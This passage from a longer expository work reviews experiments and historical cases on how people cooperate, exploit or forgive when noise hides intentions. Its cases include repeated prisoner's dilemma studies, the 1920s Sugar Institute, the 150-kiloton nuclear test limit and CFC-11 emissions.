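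Charness and Dufwenberg's follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), tested the two ideas more directly by replacing the free messages with a ready-made promise that trustees could send or withhold. Behaviour was much the same as with no messages. If people kept promises mainly because they dislike lying, a ready-made promise should have bound them nearly as well as a handwritten one. Charness and Dufwenberg conclude that the results mainly support guilt aversion. A standard promise may do little to change what either side expects.

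The trustees might instead have been worried about the experimenters, who could trace decisions through identification numbers. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat in which the experimenters could not do this, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Trustees apparently kept their promises even when their decisions could not be traced. They also had nothing to gain later from doing so, unlike players who send messages about their intentions in a repeated game, where the partner can respond to a broken promise.

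### When the truster will find out

Charness and Dufwenberg left open whether trustees would feel worse about not rolling if the truster would find out. Tadelis (2008), in *The Power of Shame and the Rationality of Trust*, proposes that much apparently unselfish behaviour comes from shame, which depends on what other people believe about a person. He distinguishes shame from altruism, a taste for fairness, reciprocity and self-image. If he is right, exposing trustees' choices should make them more honest even when it changes nobody's payoff, and trusters who understand this should be more willing to take part. Tadelis reports that new experiments confirmed the theory's predictions.

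This fits poorly with the suggestion that image hardly matters to reciprocity. But the Frankfurt experiment compared full exposure with a timer that almost never intervened, so trustees may have felt nearly equally exposed in both versions. Trustees can also feel both shame and guilt. Cover removes the shame of being found out but not the guilt, which would explain why many trustees stay honest when nobody can catch them and more do when somebody can.

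### What separates the designs

Whether the other person acted first matters less than van der Weele and colleagues hoped. In Jena, having a trusting partner made people fairer when they had no cover, but cover still increased selfishness by about as much as in dictator games. How much the partner risked might matter more. Regner's trusters stood to lose only 1 by taking part, and 95 per cent took part in the first round, so trustees could hardly see this as a sign of great trust. Frankfurt trusters could lose everything, but trustees there were more selfish overall, so the bigger risk did not make up for the higher price of fairness.

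The noise also works differently. With the timer or the override, chance can produce a fair outcome as well as an unfair one, so an honest trustee cannot prove their honesty. Charness and Dufwenberg's die can only hurt the truster. A truster who gets 12 dollars knows that the trustee rolled, because nothing else pays 12, and an honest trustee has a five in six chance of being recognised. People who are honest partly for the credit should therefore be more likely to stay honest with the die. This can't be the whole explanation, since a return that arrived in Regner and Matthey's game was equally good proof, and about a third of reciprocators still offered less.

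Promises have the clearest effect. Charness and Dufwenberg showed that they make trustees more honest when their choices are hidden. But because the experiment always hid the trustee's choice, it did not show that promises stop people from taking advantage of that cover. Ten of the 48 trustees who promised to roll did not.

Those ten also make it hard for a truster who gets nothing after a promise to tell whether the promise was broken. Of the 38 trustees who promised and rolled, about 6 would be expected to fail through bad luck, so the chance that the promise had been broken was 61 per cent. Without messages, the chance that a truster who got nothing had a trustee who did not roll was 92 per cent. Because promises make honest partners more common, they also make bad luck a more believable excuse for people who break them.

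## Repeated games: whether lenient partners are exploited

A truster who gets nothing back in a one-shot trust game has no way to respond. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Rose can respond to a missing cap by withholding her next one, so overlooking it is a choice. Several experiments with noisy repeated games show how often people make that choice and how much they lose by it.

### What leniency earned at Harvard

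Fudenberg and colleagues ran four versions of their game. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. The error rate was always 1/8 and the chance of another round 7/8. After each match, players were paired with someone they had never met, so a defector could not carry a bad reputation into the next match. In the 3-point version, the only equilibrium is for both players always to defect. The other three versions also have equilibria in which both players start by cooperating.

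The researchers listed twenty strategies, some taken from players' own descriptions, and estimated which mix best explained the intended moves in the last four matches, allowing for occasional slips. The method worked well on simulated data, but it can miss strategies used by fewer than about one player in twenty. They then simulated what each strategy would earn against the estimated mix.

| Benefit to the partner | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 8 points |
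|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds | 32% | 49% | 61% | 59% |
| Players who always defect | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| Players with a lenient strategy | 18% | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| *Expected points per match* | | | | |
| Always defecting | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Grim Trigger | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Best lenient strategy in use | 2.4 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Best strategy that opens with a defection, then cooperates conditionally | 2.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 | 29.7 |

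Lenient strategies did better than always defecting in the three versions with cooperative equilibria, and worse in the fourth, the 3-point version. Players seem to have noticed the difference. In the three more rewarding versions, between 63 and 67 per cent kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. In the 3-point version, the figure is 29 per cent in the published table but 17 per cent in the text. Players who gave more in a dictator game at the end of the session had not been more lenient, so kindness does not explain the pattern.

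A calculation with two strategies shows why the stakes matter so much. Some players always defect, and the rest retaliate only after two defections in a row. The table gives the average points per match when each move has a one-in-eight chance of being reversed.

| Benefit to the partner | Two lenient players, each | Lenient player against a defector | Defector against a lenient player | Two defectors, each | Leniency pays if defectors are fewer than |
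|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6.9 | −4.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 | never |
| 4 points | 13.8 | −3.0 | 11.9 | 2.0 | 28% |
| 5 points | 20.7 | −2.0 | 15.4 | 3.0 | 52% |
| 8 points | 41.5 | 1.0 | 25.9 | 6.0 | 76% |

A lenient player who meets a defector ends up about 5 points worse off on average than if she had defected too. She intends to cooperate in the first two rounds and whenever chance hides one of his defections, about 3.3 rounds in an average match, and loses an average of 1.5 points in each. The benefit doesn't affect this loss, but it does affect the gain from meeting another lenient player. When the benefit is 8 points, two lenient players each earn nearly 16 points more than a defector would earn from either of them, so leniency earns more than defection even when most players are defectors. When the benefit is 3 points, a defector earns more from a lenient player than another lenient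 player does, so leniency earns less than defection no matter how many players are lenient.

The defectors at Harvard therefore did exploit lenient partners, in that they took points from them and gave little back, but they earned less than the people they exploited. In the 8-point version, players whose choices best fitted always defecting earned about 0.9 points a round less than everyone else. They may never have found this out, because someone who defects in every round soon meets retaliation and cannot tell this from a partner who was always going to defect. In that version, 16 per cent of players defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds.

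Always defecting is also a crude way to exploit someone. Against a partner like Rose, who retaliates only after two defections in a row, a subtler player would defect only when his own previous move came out as cooperation. In the 8-point game, he would get about 46 points a match and Rose 17, whereas two honest lenient players would get 41.5 each. Rose would probably not notice for some time, because under her rule she would retaliate in only about one round in twenty.

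Hardly any players seem to have exploited lenient partners. The list of twenty strategies included several that open with a defection to exploit a lenient partner, one that alternates between defecting and cooperating, and one that cooperates once and then defects for good. The estimated shares of the exploiting strategies were close to zero in the three versions where leniency was common. This fits the small advantage they offered. Opening with a defection beat the best cooperative strategy by 5.3 per cent in the 4-point version but by only 0.2 per cent in the 8-point one. The advantage was small because many players were not lenient, or were lenient and then unforgiving.

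Three qualifications apply. The list of strategies did not include the subtler method, so the estimates would have assigned anyone who used it to another strategy. Matches were short, so players had little time to learn a partner's limits. A few of the players who reported trying to blame the computer may have done so, but too inconsistently for the estimation method to detect.

Lenient rules also differ in how easily a partner can exploit them. Many players used a rule that cooperates until two consecutive rounds each contain a defection by either player, and then defects for good. Without noise, a partner could defect once and go back to cooperating without any penalty. Noise protects the lenient player, because after a deliberate defection, an accidental one by either player in the next round would end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that in the 8-point game this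 rule is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3 and 28 per cent, but not when there are no errors.

### When players can see what a partner meant

Noise can damage cooperation by making honest players suspect one another or by letting dishonest players hide. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) separated noise from hiding by showing players both their partner's actual move and the intended one. The paper compared this game with the usual one, in which intentions stay hidden, and with one in which moves always came out as intended. The comparison covers 338 people and only the 3-point and 8-point versions. The table gives results for the last four matches.

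| | 3 points: no noise | 3 points: noise, intentions visible | 3 points: noise, intentions hidden | 8 points: no noise | 8 points: noise, intentions visible | 8 points: noise, intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, first round | 73% | 75% | 54% | 83% | 86% | 76% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 49% | 60% | 32% | 78% | 75% | 59% |
| Players who always defect | 18% | 18% | 29% | 7% | 10% | 23% |
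| Points per match, always defecting | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Points per match, best cooperative strategy | 5.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 44 | 38 | 30 |

Accidental defections did almost no harm to cooperation when everyone could see that they were accidents. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players responded to the intention 82 per cent of the time. In the 3-point game, about 15 per cent of players punished accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. In the 8-point game, about 19 per cent forgave partners who had meant to defect if chance had turned the defection into cooperation.

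Nearly all the damage therefore came from hidden intentions. Some of it was the breakdown of cooperation between people who might otherwise have trusted each other, but some was present in the first round, before anyone could have misread a partner. In the 3-point game, 54 per cent of players intended to cooperate in that round when intentions were hidden, compared with 75 per cent when they were visible. In the 8-point game the figures were 76 and 86 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated share of players who always defected was also higher in both games when intentions were hidden.

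Players deliberately defected more when intentions were hidden, but not in a way that relied on cover, because a player who defects in every round soon stands out from the accidental defections. Players using noise as cover would defect now and then in an otherwise cooperative match, and the estimates showed hardly any sign of that.

The payoffs suggest a simpler reason for the extra defectors. People who defected from the first round may have stopped expecting cooperation to work. Hiding intentions had little effect on the earnings from always defecting, which rose from 19 to 21 points a match in the 8-point game and fell slightly in the 3-point game. But it reduced the earnings of the best cooperative strategy by 8 points in the 8-point game and by nearly half in the 3-point game, where it also removed every cooperative equilibrium.

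The motive remains a guess, because Rand and colleagues did not ask participants about it, and the payoffs partly reflect how many defectors each group happened to contain. The groups also consisted of different people, tested over several years. However, another comparison suggests the same thing. In the 8-point game with hidden intentions, Fudenberg and colleagues also tried an error rate of one in sixteen. If people defected whenever chance gave them an excuse, this group should have contained more defectors than the group with no noise. It contained fewer, 11 per cent against 16, though the difference could be due to chance. It also cooperated slightly more, in 82 per cent of rounds against 78.

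Hidden intentions also made players more lenient. In the 8-point game, they overlooked a first defection 66 per cent of the time when intentions were hidden, 55 per cent when they were visible and 42 per cent when there was no noise. They also looked further back when intentions were hidden, with only 43 per cent of the cooperative strategies relying on the last round or less, compared with 81 per cent when intentions were visible. Players were apparently using the longer record to infer their partners' intentions.

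How people describe an accident affects how much others excuse it. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people online to rate how intentional a bad outcome was, from 1 to 7. They rated it 2.27 when the instructions described an error that changed the player's move, and 3.33 when the instructions described a lottery with the same odds that the player had chosen. A party that wants leniency therefore gains by presenting a failure as interference with its choice rather than as a risk it chose to take.

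### When a bad signal can prove a defection

A player usually doubts whether a defection was deliberate. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested how leniency changed when some of that doubt was removed. After every round, both players saw two signals, one of each player's move, and each signal was wrong one time in five. In one group, the errors were independent. In the other, the signals were either both right or both wrong if the players had made the same choice, and the errors were independent if their choices had differed.

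In the second group, two different signals therefore proved that one player had defected, and a player who had cooperated knew it was the partner. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the signals differed 68 per cent of the time. In theory, the second group could sustain full cooperation if players defected for ever after the first mismatch. The first group could not sustain any cooperation in theory, because it needed an 81 per cent chance of another round and the chance was 80 per cent. Before each match, the partners had two minutes to chat.

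Cooperation was about the same in both groups, at 79 per cent with independent errors and 78 per cent with linked ones, but the 136 participants reached those rates in different ways.

| Last three matches | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after own signal was good and the partner's was bad | 79% | 33% |
| Defected after cooperating and seeing two good signals | 9% | 5% |
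| Estimated share who always cooperate | 76% | 26% |
| Estimated share who defect for ever after the first mismatch | 5% | 40% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 12% | 6% |
| Fall in cooperation from round 1 to round 5 | 9 points | 19 points |

Bao and colleagues say players responded more harshly to a mismatch because it left no wiggle room around bad signals. Rose usually let a bad signal go when she could tell herself it might be an error, and usually retaliated when she could not. Here it was the victim who used the wiggle room, to avoid conflict. Even so, a third of players in the linked group kept cooperating after a signal that proved their partner had defected, so doubt is not the only reason for leniency.

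Proof of defection did not make cooperation more common because some people in the group with linked errors still defected, and the punishments that followed never ended. With independent errors, many such defections drew no response and the match continued.

The group with independent errors also tests for exploitation, because about three quarters of its players were apparently willing to cooperate whatever happened. Defecting against such a player earned 34 units a round instead of 26, but most players passed up this gain. Only 12 per cent always defected, and players defected after an apparently successful round 9 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the linked group. Both figures differ from the linked group's in the direction one would expect if doubt gives cover, but each difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

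The chat probably contributed a lot to this. In nearly all conversations the partners tried to coordinate, usually by proposing that both cooperate, which comes close to a promise. Promises made trustees in one-shot games more honest even when chance hid their choices, and they may have done the same here. Because everyone could chat, the experiment cannot show how much more exploitation there would have been without it. The estimate of three quarters may also be too high, since in matches with few defections a player who would eventually have retaliated cannot be told apart from one who never would. Never retaliating was still the most common strategy when the researchers added fourteen more strategies to their list.

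### Claiming an accident

When Bill's cap goes missing, he will usually say something about it. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players send messages too. In each round, 158 people in Nottingham chose a move and one of two messages, "I chose A" or "I chose B", and the partner saw both the message and the actual move. Another 154 people played without messages. The error rate and the chance of another round were the same as at Harvard, and the partner's benefit was 3 or 4 points.

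Messages were free and nobody could check them, so a defector could always claim to have meant to cooperate. In both versions, players made that claim for about 40 per cent of their deliberate defections and admitted the rest. They lied more often about the first defection of a match, just over half the time. They became more honest as the match went on, especially after the partner had admitted defecting, perhaps because by then they were defecting to punish the partner and wanted the partner to know it.

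When a defection came with a claim of good intentions, the partner had little reason to believe the claim. Chance had caused only 24 per cent of these defections in the 4-point version and 8 per cent in the 3-point version, and the other claims were false. Partners still responded to the claim. The table shows how often they meant to cooperate in the next round.

| What the partner had just done | 3 points | 4 points |
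|---|---|---|
| Defected and claimed good intentions, after a round that looked cooperative | 31% | 52% |
| Defected and admitted it, after a round that looked cooperative | 14% | 29% |
| Defected and claimed good intentions, twice in a row | 7% | 16% |

People believed a partner with a clean record who claimed that a defection was an accident, but stopped believing the claim the second time. That is a reasonable rule, but it means that a first lie nearly always works better than the truth. In the 4-point version, the false claim raised the chance of cooperation by 23 percentage points. The partner's cooperation is worth 4 points, discounted for the chance that noise reverses it or the match ends, so the lie was worth about 0.6 points to a defector who had already saved up to 2 points by defecting. The estimated strategies show the same bias, with about 30 per cent of players in that version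 retaliating at once against a defector who admitted it but waiting for a second offence if the defector claimed an accident.

Players who always defected but always claimed to have cooperated earned more than those who always defected and admitted it, 0.39 points a round against 0.26 in the 3-point version and 0.99 against 0.80 in the 4-point version. These liars earned more than any other type in the 3-point version and about as much as the cooperators in the 4-point version. They were the clearest case in any of the repeated games of players profiting from cover. They made up 20 per cent of players in the 3-point version but only 6 per cent in the 4-point version. Arechar and colleagues suggest that many defectors disliked lying or never learned that it earned more points.

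Allowing these claims did not harm cooperation where cooperation was already worthwhile. In the 4-point version, the share of rounds in which players intended to cooperate rose from 33 per cent without messages to 44 per cent with them. In the 3-point version, it fell from 25 to 21 per cent, which could be chance, and first-round cooperation fell from 39 to 28 per cent. Arechar and colleagues think that when cooperation doesn't pay, nobody believes a friendly message, and sending messages may have made players more suspicious. Their results also suggest that lies and true excuses can coexist. Lenient partners lose something to the lies, but when the stakes are high, the true excuses keep cooperation going in enough matches to make up for it.

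The results for Nottingham players without messages also help check the calculation of how many defectors a lenient player can tolerate. In the 4-point version, leniency stops being worthwhile once more than about 28 per cent of partners always defect. At Harvard the estimated share was 17 per cent, and lenient players did better than defectors. At Nottingham it was 44 per cent, and cooperative strategies earned an average of 0.74 points a round, compared with 0.75 for always defecting. The rules were the same, so whether leniency was worthwhile depended on who else was playing, which is hard for Rose to know in advance.

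Many Nottingham players avoided some of the damage without being lenient. A third of those in the 4-point version without messages played what Arechar and colleagues call apologetic Tit for Tat. It copies the partner's last move, except that a player whose accidental defection provoked the partner's retaliation keeps cooperating. This ends the alternating defections that follow an accident under ordinary Tit for Tat. A defector gains nothing extra, because the player overlooks only retaliation that they know they caused.

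### Apologies that cost something

A message saying "I meant to cooperate" is an apology that takes almost no effort. In *On the acceptance of apologies*, Urs Fischbacher and Verena Utikal (2013) tested how victims respond to apologies when they can punish the person who harmed them. People who apologised were punished less than people who said nothing when it was unclear whether the harm was intended, but more when it was clearly deliberate. The people who had caused harm seemed to understand this, since they apologised mostly when they feared punishment and when the victim could not easily tell what they had intended. Such an apology is therefore most useful when the victim cannot tell whether it is true.

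Making apologies expensive reduces the problem. Suppose that when Bill's cap fails to arrive, he can pay Rose some points, and she then overlooks the failure completely. If he means to cooperate, he has to pay in one round out of eight. If he means to defect, he has to pay in seven out of eight. Defecting therefore saves him an average of 1.5 points per round but costs him an extra three quarters of the price of an apology, so he gains nothing by defecting once that price reaches 2 points, the cost of cooperating.

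An apology can also require Bill to give up too many points. In the 8-point game, if Bill doesn't apologise and Rose plays Tit for Tat, he loses about 5.25 points on average to her retaliation. An honest Bill will therefore give up as many as 5.25 points to apologise. If an apology takes between 2 and 5.25 points, honest players apologise and deliberate defection gains nothing. In the 4-point game the range is only 2 to 2.6 points, and in the 3-point game it disappears, because Bill loses slightly less than 2 points to retaliation. Rose also could not safely show any leniency in the 3-point game.

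The right payment may not fully compensate Rose. When an 8-point benefit fails to arrive, a payment of 2 points deters Bill from defecting but covers only a quarter of her loss. Bill would lose more by compensating her fully than by accepting retaliation, so he would choose retaliation. If Rose wants partners to admit honest accidents, she has to accept less than full compensation for them.

Luis Martinez-Vaquero, The Anh Han and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion about cost in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*. In their evolutionary model, players agree to cooperate over a repeated prisoner's dilemma but sometimes fail by mistake, and successful strategies spread through the population. When players could not apologise, they tended to respond to a failure by defecting for the rest of the encounter. When they could, agreements could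 survive even frequent mistakes, and cooperation rose, but only if apologising cost enough. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this minimum cost a sincerity threshold. Below it, a player can profit by breaking the agreement on purpose and then apologising, which makes forgiveness a losing strategy.

The model shows that costly apologies can deter false ones, and the calculation for Bill and Rose suggests why, but both assume that Rose can collect the payment. A rival who has just broken an agreement may refuse to pay. A rich player may also treat a sum that would deter a poor one as a small fee for defecting.

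### Groups as players

The players in all these experiments were individuals, but parties to a treaty or a business agreement usually decide in groups. Groups could exploit noise more skilfully, because several people may spot an opportunity that one would miss and because they can share the blame. Psychologists have often found that groups compete harder than individuals in prisoner's dilemmas without noise.

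In *Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies* (2019), Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui compared groups with individuals in the noisy repeated game. Participants picked whole strategies from a long list instead of choosing one move at a time, so the researchers did not have to infer strategies from behaviour. Groups chose forgiving strategies and Tit for Tat more often than individuals did. Both groups and individuals chose always defecting more than any other strategy, and they cooperated at similar rates overall. Neither experimented much with new strategies in later matches.

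Discussion therefore made groups no more inclined to defect than individuals, and somewhat more inclined to return to cooperation. This is mildly reassuring, but the members of a laboratory group have only just met and play for their own money. They have no superiors to satisfy, no faction that opposed the agreement from the start, and no department that can cheat without telling the others. An organisation can break an agreement that most of its leaders meant to keep, and those leaders can then honestly report that they intended to comply. None of the experiments includes a player with intentions divided in this way.

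## Records of rivals who agreed to hold back

Companies and governments that promise one another restraint usually remain rivals for years and have far more at stake than players in laboratory games. American sugar refiners in the 1920s, the nuclear superpowers in the 1970s and 1980s, and the countries that banned ozone-destroying chemicals all had to decide whether a bad result was an accident or a deliberate breach. Their records show what the accused said and how the others responded.

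### The Sugar Institute

In 1927, American cane sugar refiners could produce far more than they could sell, and some won customers with secret discounts. A defence witness quoted in *United States v. Sugar Institute* (1934), the trial judgment in a later antitrust case, estimated that these firms discounted 60 to 70 per cent of the sugar they sold that year. Five other refiners never gave secret discounts.

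All but one of the country's fifteen cane refiners then formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute, and in January 1928 they adopted a Code of Ethics. Their main promise, as the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised it, was to announce prices publicly and keep to them until they publicly changed them. They also agreed not to favour any customer, and they tried to limit sales contracts to thirty days. Although the refiners never fixed prices or output, Genesove and Mullin (1999) argue in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that their main aim was collusion, and that the code served it by making price cuts easier to detect. Within a year, the refiners had doubled their Lerner index, which measures how far price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit.

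A refiner who lost sales could rarely tell why. A price rise took effect the day after a refiner announced it, so customers bought most of their sugar in bursts, ordering at the old price and taking delivery over the following weeks. A refiner who did badly in a burst might have lost business to a secret discount or to a rival who gave customers more than thirty days to take delivery, or demand in its region might have been weak. Customers' accounts were unreliable because they could gain by falsely claiming that a competitor had offered them a better deal. The trial judge found little direct evidence that many did so, but he thought the refiners' fear of it was genuine.

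Genesove and Mullin drew on the private notes of Louis Place, a vice-president of the McCahan refinery in Philadelphia, who attended the Institute's meetings and wrote the notes for about six colleagues. In March 1929, he recorded a complaint from California and Hawaiian, the large refiner that had stayed outside the Institute. Its president, Rolph, suspected that eastern refiners had taken some of his sales by not enforcing the thirty-day limit. Rolph said he would investigate and cut his price if he found that his share of sales had been too small. Judge Ballou, the Institute's executive secretary, replied that if everyone reported their sales, nobody could invent "an imaginary grievance".

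The refiners did not give Ballou what he wanted. They agreed to report production, deliveries and stocks, but the Institute sent out only the totals. A refiner could then see whether its own share had fallen, but not who had gained. American, the largest refiner, refused from the start to report sales. Ballou tried sending the sales totals only to refiners who contributed, but by May 1930 only four southern refiners still did, and the Institute gave up.

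Refusing to report was poor evidence of cheating. Genesove and Mullin think that Colonial, one of the smallest refiners, probably withheld its sales figures to hide violations, some of which it later admitted. But Arbuckle Brothers refused just as firmly, and the trial judge named it among the five refiners that had never given secret discounts. Large firms could refuse for an ordinary commercial reason, since they would reveal more to competitors than they would learn in return. Their refusals made Colonial's look less suspicious, as did Colonial's public statements. In May 1929, about four months before it admitted violations of its own, Colonial told the other directors that refiners should open their books to any investigation of a violation.

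To check suspicions, the Institute set up an Enforcement Committee and hired outside investigators, partly because refiners did not trust the Institute's staff. An employee named Patterson found that a grocery company had ties to warehouses, which could hide a discount as free storage. The company's supplier, Godchaux, objected, and the committee agreed to a fresh investigation by an outside firm. Godchaux later called Patterson biased and barred him from its offices. It also withdrew its permission for an audit of its stocks, saying that Colonial had not submitted to one. The Institute did not know which warehouses Colonial was using.

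Genesove and Mullin found only one case of deliberate misreporting, and it concerned contracts. Each refiner reported how much sugar its customers had ordered without yet specifying the grades they wanted. A large balance near the thirty-day deadline suggested that the refiner was letting customers keep the old price longer. In January 1930, National, the second-largest refiner, told Place that it had definite evidence of false reports. At the meeting that followed, American and Spreckels admitted that A&P, the grocery chain, had sent them dummy instructions that it meant to cancel later. They had counted the contracts as specified. National had received similar instructions and refused them.

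A&P really had sent instructions, so the two refiners had not invented a number. They had read "specified" loosely, and a vague rule gives cover for that. A few other irregularities in the same reports apparently came from sincere misunderstandings about how to classify a contract, so an innocent explanation was possible until the accused refiners described the instructions.

In response, National refused to supply its own contract figures or to force customers to take delivery. A week later it agreed to resume reporting, on the understanding that everyone's reports would be honest. Several circumstances allowed the retaliation to be proportionate and brief. The refiners met often, so they could demand an explanation before cutting prices. National had received the same offer from A&P, so it knew what the others had probably done. A general price war would have cost National more than the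 false reports did. The Institute also had few other ways to punish members, because expulsion required the votes of two thirds of the directors present at a specially called meeting.

Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, the refiners could investigate before retaliating, which let them keep some suspicions from turning into price wars. But Rolph's threat shows that an unverified suspicion could still have started one.

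The later court cases did not settle who had cheated. The government sued the refiners for restraining trade, the courts ruled against the Institute in 1934 and 1936, and its members dissolved it. The judge noted that two of the five refiners who had never discounted earned substantially less in 1928 to 1931 than in 1925 to 1927, while several former discounters earned substantially more. This might be because some firms kept discounting secretly, or because discounting stopped, since the firms that had been giving the discounts had the most to gain from stopping.

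Genesove and Mullin found no sign of false figures for production, deliveries or sales. They suggest that a consistent lie would have been hard to maintain, because brokers, customers and records of raw sugar purchases offered other evidence. But nobody audited the figures, so the absence of detected lies is only moderately reassuring. In August 1933 the refiners sought stronger checks by drafting a new industry code under New Deal legislation, with periodic audits of every refiner's books and damages for violations. The secretary of agriculture rejected it because it did too little to protect consumers.

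### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Each promised not to conduct underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. They also agreed to test only at designated sites and to exchange data about the geology there. Neither ratified the treaty for many years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit.

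Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for just under the 150-kiloton limit may come out above it. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side raised this problem in 1974 and suggested an understanding about mistakes. The two governments agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. Either could ask for consultations about a breach. The United States added that it would review each one to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

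Neither side could observe whether a breach was unintended, so the limits on size and number, "slight" and "one or two", could do most to prevent abuse. The allowance was worth little. Suppose a country holds ten tests a year near the 150-kiloton limit, and its yields vary around the planned figure with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. To keep the chance of a breach at 5 per cent per test, it must plan for about 129 kilotons. If it accepts two breaches a year, it can plan for about 138. A government could also plan two tests a year at 165 kilotons and call them accidents, but it would gain only 10 per cent over the limit in each. Rose loses little by this kind of leniency, because each excused defection is small.

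The larger difficulty was measuring the tests from abroad. American seismologists estimated Soviet yields from the strength of the seismic waves that reached their instruments. In a commonly used formula, magnitude, the logarithmic measure of that strength, rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so doubling the yield adds only 0.23. If the rock beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, a Soviet explosion will look larger than an American one of the same size. Seismologists call this difference path bias, and small changes in the correction for it greatly change the yield estimate.

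| Correction for path bias (magnitude units) | Estimated yield of a test that looks like 300 kilotons without a correction |
|---|---|
| None | 300 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 221 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 162 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 119 kilotons |

If the correction is right, random errors will still make about half of all tests held at exactly 150 kilotons appear to exceed the limit, but those errors will average out over many tests. A wrong correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more tests do not remove the error, just as a longer record did not help Rose when she had the accident rate wrong.

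In March 1983, President Reagan said at a news conference that there was every reason to believe the Soviet Union had violated the treaty many times. His administration's report to Congress the following January was more cautious, acknowledging ambiguities in the evidence and calling some tests likely violations. In his covering message, Reagan wrote that all parties must comply with agreements if arms control is to have credibility (Reagan Library, 1984).

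The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sets out the accusers' case. Most of the suspicious tests took place at Shagan River in eastern Kazakhstan. In 1977, the Carter administration introduced a correction for path bias, which brought estimates of around 300 kilotons within the limit. Critics thought officials had adjusted the measurements to avoid a confrontation. Within a year, some Soviet tests appeared to be about twice the limit even after the correction.

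That sequence would be expected if Soviet planners had learned how much the Americans would overlook and used the extra room. But it also fits Soviet compliance. If the correction was too small, a Soviet test at 150 kilotons would still have looked too large. Planners who had been testing well below the limit could then have doubled their yields without breaking the treaty. Choosing between the explanations required a better estimate of the bias, which the sequence could not provide.

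The Reagan administration responded by withholding ratification until the Soviet Union accepted stricter verification. The limit survived, and Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine judge in *Science and Global Security* that both sides have observed it since 1977. In repeated-game terms, the United States accused its partner of defecting but did not openly defect in return.

*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, gives the technical argument for stricter verification. Seismic estimates of yield from a distance were not accurate enough, so American officials favoured CORRTEX, a hydrodynamic method that measures the shock wave close to the explosion. After negotiations that began in November 1987, the two governments agreed in June 1990 to allow hydrodynamic measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of tests planned above 35. The treaty came into force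 that December. The thresholds apply to the yield the testing country declares, so detecting a large test declared as a small one still depended on seismology.

By then, the case that the Soviets had violated the treaty had weakened. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued that analysts had overestimated Soviet yields by failing to allow properly for differences between the test sites, and that this had led to incorrect claims of cheating. Reagan left the treaty out of a later noncompliance report and said he would report on it.

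Seismologists later re-estimated the yields of 66 Soviet explosions by combining two kinds of seismic wave. They put the uncertainty at about 14 per cent for all but the smallest explosions, and their results agreed closely with yields that Soviet scientists had published for large explosions in 1971 and 1972. The largest underground explosion at Shagan River was about 193 kilotons, in July 1973, a year before the treaty was signed. If that is right, no later test there came near 300 kilotons. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a test of 160 kilotons, but the understanding of 1974 allowed for occasional slight excesses, as long as they were not habitual.

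Beyond their technical correction, Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then called it a fatal flaw in seismic verification because they wanted nuclear testing to continue. This claim about motive is harder to prove than a technical one, but it identifies a use of noise that the laboratory games leave out. A party that wants to get out of an agreement can cite doubtful evidence that its rival cheated, and the rival may be unable to prove its innocence.

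### CFC-11

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The Protocol required production of ozone-depleting substances to end by 2010 (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*).

The ban could not end emissions at once because foam in old buildings and chillers holds CFC-11 and releases it over decades. Emissions after 2010 could therefore have an innocent explanation. Scientists could estimate the world's total emissions from the change in the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere and the amount that sunlight destroys each year. But they could not tell from that total whether the gas came from a demolished office block or had just been made in a factory.

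In 2018, American scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had unexpectedly risen. According to Chemistry World, this led to suspicion that somebody was making the chemical in breach of the Montreal Protocol. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, and *The New York Times* reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using it.

Leakage from old foam was a weak explanation for a rise in emissions. If the foam releases a steady fraction of the gas it holds, emissions fall every year as the stock shrinks. They can rise only if something makes the gas escape faster, such as a wave of demolition. That was possible in a rapidly rebuilding country, so the scientists needed to know where the extra gas came from and how the amount changed over time.

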